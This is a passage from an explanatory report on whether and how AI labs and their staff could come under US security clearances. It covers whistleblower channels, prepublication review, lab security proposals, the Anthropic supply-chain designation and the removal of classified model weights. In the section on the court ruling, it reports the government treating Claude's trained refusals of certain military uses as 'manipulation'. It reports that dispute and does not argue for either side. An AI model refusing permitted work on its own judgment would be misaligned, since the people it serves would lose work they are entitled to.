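The researcher could lawfully report the model's mistakes about the trucks to the inspector general if they used an approved classified system. They could describe the real images and the model's errors, and the inspector general could then investigate how the agency had used the model. But the inspector general's office might send its findings only to the department, not to the lab.

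Giving the same account to a newspaper could be a crime, even if the failure was real and the public would want to know. Courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense to charges under the Espionage Act. Reality Winner, who worked for an intelligence contractor, sent a news site one classified report about Russian attempts to interfere in the 2016 election. In 2018 a judge sentenced her to 63 months in prison.

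Even if the agency refused to approve an unclassified account of the failure, the researcher could still tell the press that AI systems sometimes misidentify vehicles, as long as the example and evidence came entirely from public or commercial work.

### Would recent warnings have been lawful?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A cleared employee could have signed that letter lawfully, because a complaint about a company's confidentiality agreements contains no classified information.

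The same test applies to "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from lab employees. Cleared signatories could lawfully argue about the speed of AI development if they relied on public information, their own opinions and unclassified work. Citing a classified test result would have broken their agreements. Signatories with access to compartmented information would also have needed a government review if the letter described that information or related activities.

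When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a company agreement that barred him from disparaging OpenAI for life. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A clearance would not have stopped him from criticizing OpenAI, because Standard Form 312 contains no promise about disparagement, but it would not have protected his equity either.

Internal objections can be risky too. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of opposing a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. It is unclear from public evidence who is right. At a defense contractor, an employee in a similar position might have a claim under section 4701 if the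 objection concerned a substantial and specific danger and went to the right manager.

### Do clearances discourage lawful warnings?

The case that clearance rules discourage warnings rests partly on how prepublication review works in practice. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, submitted his memoir for review before publishing it in 2020. The official who reviewed it with him concluded that it no longer contained classified information, but the White House ordered another review and then sued him. A judge refused to block the book, which had already reached booksellers, but warned that Bolton had probably broken his agreements. The government dropped the civil case a year later. A lab engineer in a similar dispute would have less money and public attention than Bolton, and might stop writing.

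Using an official channel has not always protected employees. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, cooperated with an inspector general's investigation into an expensive surveillance program. He later spoke to a reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with 10 felonies. They dropped those charges the next year, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but by then he had lost his career. Because he had also spoken to the press, the case does not prove that the government punished him for using the official channel.

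The political climate could make cleared employees more cautious. In September 2026 the administration was considering a large expansion of nondisclosure agreements for federal staff (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). Democrats from Virginia responded with a bill to strengthen whistleblower protection. The nondisclosure agreements would not automatically apply to a lab's employees, but agencies could put similar terms in contracts.

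People who think the formal channels are good enough can cite a 2019 case in which an intelligence official complained to an inspector general about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible. The acting director of national intelligence initially withheld it from Congress, but lawmakers received it within weeks and began an impeachment inquiry. The official did not have to leak classified information. The case is weaker evidence that the people who run these channels are secure in their jobs, because the president later dismissed the inspector general.

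The "Right to Warn" letter also supports this side, because commercial agreements discouraged its signatories from speaking out even without government secrecy. Standard Form 312 expressly preserves whistleblower rights, while those employees said their companies did less to protect such rights. Section 4701 also offers researchers at defense contractors a jury trial, which many AI employees elsewhere cannot get.

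There is no known public case of the government punishing a cleared AI lab employee for an unclassified warning. This is weak evidence that such warnings are safe to give, because few such employees existed until recently and people who stay silent leave no record. The formal channels seem most useful for reporting a specific failure in a government contract, which an inspector general can investigate. They are much less useful to an engineer who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, because no inspector general can order labs to slow down. That engineer would need to persuade Congress or the public, often without the classified evidence.

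## Could a whole lab be brought under clearance, and could it leave?

The government cannot use the rule to force a clearance on a lab. A facility clearance depends on a signed agreement and a need for classified information, so a lab can refuse one or give one up. However, the government can impose serious consequences on a lab that refuses, and a lab that had trained its main model on classified data might have to give up that model to leave the program.

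No known published proposal would place a whole frontier lab under a facility clearance. Some writers want personnel clearances for research staff, while others focus on stronger security.

### What a lab signs

A cleared company's duties rest largely on DD Form 441, its security agreement with the government. The government describes the form as "a legal basis for imposing" the program's requirements, according to OMB.report's *Department of Defense Security Agreement*. In the edition issued by the Department of Defense (2020), the main terms are:

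- The company maintains security controls that meet the rule, including later revisions that the government decides national security demands.
- The government gives information the least restrictive classification that protects it properly.
- The government grants personnel clearances to eligible employees who need access.
- Government reviewers can examine the company's security at reasonable intervals and must report deficiencies in writing.
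- Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' written notice, but its terms continue for as long as the company holds classified information.

The company accepts later revisions in advance, so the government can tighten the rule without a new signature. A company that dislikes a change can object or leave, but it has no right to stay on the old terms. The agreement also does not require the government to pay for the company's security, although a separate contract can.

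A lab cannot volunteer its whole staff for clearances either, because it cannot request them for people who don't need them. The government would have to give all the example lab's core researchers classified work, or change the rule, before the lab could get them all cleared.

Other laws might let the government force a lab to do particular work. Presidents have used the Defense Production Act, for example, to make companies give government orders priority. The rule does not cite that act as a legal authority, and no court is known to have decided whether an order under the act could make a lab sign DD Form 441.

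### How the government could press a lab

An agency can make a clearance a condition of a contract by designing the work so that it requires classified information. The lab can decline, but refusing becomes more expensive as the government's share of its revenue grows.

Access to government data and sites could work the same way. The national laboratories hold decades of scientific data that could help train AI models, and Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 to develop models with industry, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. If the department offered its most useful data or computers only inside classified facilities, an AI lab that wanted them would need cleared staff.

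An agency could also gradually classify more of its joint work with a lab. Suppose the example lab and an agency start an unclassified project on finding software flaws. The agency later classifies the flaws in military software, and then the methods for finding them. Each change would bring more researchers into the program, even if nobody proposed clearing the whole lab. The lab's independent research would generally stay outside the program, because the government can rarely classify information it does not own or control.

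The government can restrict who works on a model without using clearances. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access along with its customers. The department lifted the controls on June 30. These details come from a Just Security article republished by Homeland Security News Wire. The article also cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, until industry objected.

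That same month, a presidential memorandum directed defense, energy and intelligence agencies to help "willing" AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". A lab might therefore get some of the benefit of government background checks without a clearance.

Even a voluntary arrangement can involve pressure. The June executive order on frontier models does not authorize mandatory approval, but De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that labs have probably cooperated with the order's unpublished review process because resisting would be worse for them. She is inferring the labs' motives, though a lab could reason the same way about a clearance.

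### The Anthropic designation

The government's dispute with Anthropic shows how far it will press a supplier over contract terms. The Department of Defense demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3, 2026. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

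The government relied on two procurement laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. On August 27, a federal court in California set aside the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the separate designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, but the restrictions remained in force as of November 13, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

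The appeals court held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the legal sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the government did not have to prove a bad motive. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat," as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

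Both laws concern procurement, so the designation was not a clearance action. The government is not publicly known to have invalidated or revoked Anthropic's facility clearance.

The designation pushed Anthropic out of defense work, whereas compulsory clearance would bring a lab under more government rules. A lab that refused a clearance would not obviously be a supply-chain risk under the court's reading, because refusing would not change how its model worked. Still, an agency could decline to buy from that lab, and the ruling suggests that courts may give the department wide discretion to decide which contract terms are essential.

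### The case for clearing much of a lab

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted to protect model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the unpublished techniques for building better models. He claimed that thousands of people at the labs knew the most important of these techniques and that the labs did almost no background checking. His proposals included isolated data centers, secure rooms for all research staff, personnel clearances, constant monitoring, and attack testing by the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body.

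Aschenbrenner argued that private companies could not stop a determined foreign government on their own. He cited a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights of a highly advanced model if the theft were its top priority, even after an intense private effort to protect them. The expert thought only something close to a government project could reduce the probability to single digits. This is weak evidence because Aschenbrenner did not name the expert or explain the calculation.

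He also pointed out that the government can threaten leakers with prison. This advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is already a crime. Classification would add penalties for other kinds of leaks, but only where the government had the power to classify the research.

Aschenbrenner predicted that labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but public evidence cannot show whether he was right because successful espionage often stays secret. According to a later review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, his forecasts about computing and energy were more convincing than those about politics, and the government's commercial deals and looser export controls did not match the security response he expected.

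The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, proposed scaling the rules to the danger of each model. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. For high-risk models, he called for government-audited data centers, federal vetting and clearance of staff, and a new classification system that would treat the models and the methods of building them as state secrets (Arnold, 2025, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*). The new system would fill a legal gap, because most commercial researchers would otherwise have no classified work to justify a clearance.

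Other proposals focus on security itself. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that labs underinvest in security because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft, and because heavy security spending can put a lab behind its competitors. Security Level 5 is the research organization RAND's term for protection against the most capable governments' top-priority attacks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the country to develop the necessary tools now, even if labs do not use all of them immediately. A bill described by ExecutiveGov would direct the NSA to write AI security guidance. Most recently, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

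A clearance would also help a lab receive classified warnings and discuss threats with intelligence agencies. But a lab could probably get much of that benefit from having a few cleared executives and security staff. The major labs already have a channel to the government through their voluntary agreements to let it test unreleased models.

### Objections and replies

The most immediate effect would be the loss of foreign researchers. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes the citizenship requirement as a barrier to bringing outside experts into government during an AI crisis. A clearance requirement covering all core research could exclude about half of the example lab's researchers. Aschenbrenner replies that only dozens of people need to know the details of a particular breakthrough, so a lab could vet and monitor them closely. That would reduce the loss, but those few people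 might include some of the lab's best foreign researchers.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* offers technology control plans as an alternative, which defense contractors and universities already use to manage export controls. A plan specifies who can use controlled technology and under what conditions, and combines staff screening with physical and computer security. Most foreign employees could keep working while the lab restricted a few sensitive tasks. But private employers cannot search intelligence records, so government help with vetting would make these plans much more useful.

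Strict security would also slow research. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how, in the most secure facilities, staff cannot bring in phones and computers have no connection to outside networks. Aschenbrenner argues that keeping 90 percent of the current speed is better for the country than losing the whole lead to theft. His 10 percent slowdown is only an illustration, and the actual slowdown could be much larger if many researchers left or could not get clearances.

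Wider secrecy would leave outside researchers with less evidence about dangerous models. De Mooy suggests the government could publish the capability thresholds that trigger a review while keeping its tests secret, as it has done with export controls on encryption. This could work for a clearance system too, but the government's secrecy about its framework for frontier models is not encouraging.

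Some critics worry that treating AI as a national security secret could make international conflict more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account of a dangerous race helps create that race. Arnold would answer that Chinese intelligence services are very likely already targeting American labs. Both could be right, because a lab can face real espionage and a government program to stop it can still make rivals more suspicious.

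The rule also fits model weights poorly. It works best when a company can mark a document and give it to the few people who need to read it. A commercial model runs on thousands of chips and answers questions from millions of people, most of whom never see the weights. If the weights were classified, the lab would have to work out whether giving users the model's answers also gave them classified information. One reply is that DD Form 441 lets the government and the company agree to adapt the rule to the company's business, which could include special procedures for weights. No public example of such an agreement is known.

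Clearing a lab's staff would not secure the hardware they use. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that parts from existing supply chains could contain Chinese tools for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years. Supporters of clearance can reply that no single measure stops every attack, so a lab should improve both its hardware and its vetting.

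DCSA already falls behind on its reviews. The government could probably give a few frontier labs priority and borrow specialists from the NSA, but that would leave fewer staff for everyone else unless the government hired more.

### Three ways to clear a lab

The example lab could clear a small subsidiary, only the lab's own leaders and security staff, or all of its core researchers. The figures in this comparison are invented.

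| | Cleared subsidiary | Leaders and security staff | All core research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that need a clearance | About 30 | About 15 | About 500 |
| Possible under the current rule | Yes, with a sponsor | Yes, with a sponsor and a classified task for each extra person | Only if all 500 have classified work |
| Classified warnings for the lab's leaders | No, if the parent is excluded | Yes | Yes |
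| Effect on foreign researchers | Small | Small | Many lose their current jobs |
| Protection for the main model | Little | Some, through better warnings | Better vetting of the people who build it |

A subsidiary would be the easiest option to close later, but it would do little to protect the main model, which would stay on the parent company's computers.

Clearing only leaders and security staff would help with foreign threats. Three officials need clearances at any cleared company. The lab could also clear its chief information security officer and a few security engineers if a contract gave them a classified task, such as responding to threat briefings. The engineers who maintained most of the lab's systems would still have to work from unclassified instructions.

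The lab could not simply combine these two options. If DCSA cleared the subsidiary by excluding the parent, the parent's executives could not receive classified warnings through the subsidiary. To get both benefits, the lab would need a separate clearance for the parent and would have to resolve the questions about its foreign directors and investor.

Clearing all core research would provide the closest government vetting, but if the lab's main product, its model, became classified, the lab could not sell it to the public. If the model stayed unclassified, DCSA would have no general duty to protect its weights, even though the people who built it had clearances.

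Clearing leaders and security staff therefore looks like the best choice for a lab that still sells its main model commercially and wants clearance mainly to get threat information. Clearing all core research would make more sense if the government decided that a model was too dangerous to sell, but that would require a much larger change than granting a facility clearance.

### How a lab would leave

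A lab can ask DCSA to end its clearance administratively, or it can give 30 days' written notice to end its security agreement (DD Form 441). It should first finish its classified contracts or arrange for another company to take them over. Ending the agreement would not automatically cancel those contracts, and the lab could be in breach if it could no longer do the work.

Under section 117.9(n) of the Code of Federal Regulations, the lab must then return or dispose of all its classified material, as it would after a revocation. It would presumably lose the usual option of keeping some material for two years after a contract ends.

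The lab may still be bound by DD Form 441 after the 30-day notice period, because the form's terms apply for as long as the lab possesses classified information. For example, they would still apply if the lab found a forgotten classified file a year later.

Leaving could be fairly simple for the example lab. Its 20 engineers see classified information only at a government site, so the lab has no classified computers or safes to clear out. It would debrief the engineers, end their access and complete the paperwork with DCSA.

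If the lab left the program, its cleared engineers would still be bound by their own lifelong promise not to reveal classified information without authorization. They repeat that promise when their clearances end, in the Department of Energy's *Security Termination* form (2025). A former cleared engineer therefore could not tell the lab's safety team about a classified failure, even years later.

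### What would happen to the models

Neither section 117.9(n) nor DD Form 441 mentions AI models, but the rule defines "material" as any product or substance "on or in which information is embodied." Weights that contained classified information would probably meet that definition. The lab would then have to surrender or destroy them, along with backups and intermediate versions saved during training.

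If the lab had trained only a separate copy of its model on classified data, it could keep the original. It would lose its work on the copy unless the agency agreed that the result was unclassified and approved its release.

The lab would have a much harder problem if it had trained its main model on classified data. Later models built from those weights, or trained on their outputs, might also contain classified information. The lab could try to remove the data from a model, but it would be difficult to prove to the agency that nothing remained. The safest solution would be to retrain from the last version that predates the classified data, which could take months of work and a great deal of computing.

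A lab that wants to be able to leave should therefore save a copy of its model before any classified training begins. It should also record which data and models contributed to each later version. Without those records, the lab might be unable to show which of its commercial models it could keep.

The agency might keep using its own copy after the lab left, if the license allowed it. In the Anthropic case, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court still gave weight to Anthropic's ability to train the model and offer updates. If the lab's researchers later found a dangerous flaw in the public version, they could send the agency an unclassified warning, but the agency would have to decide whether to fix its copy or stop using it.
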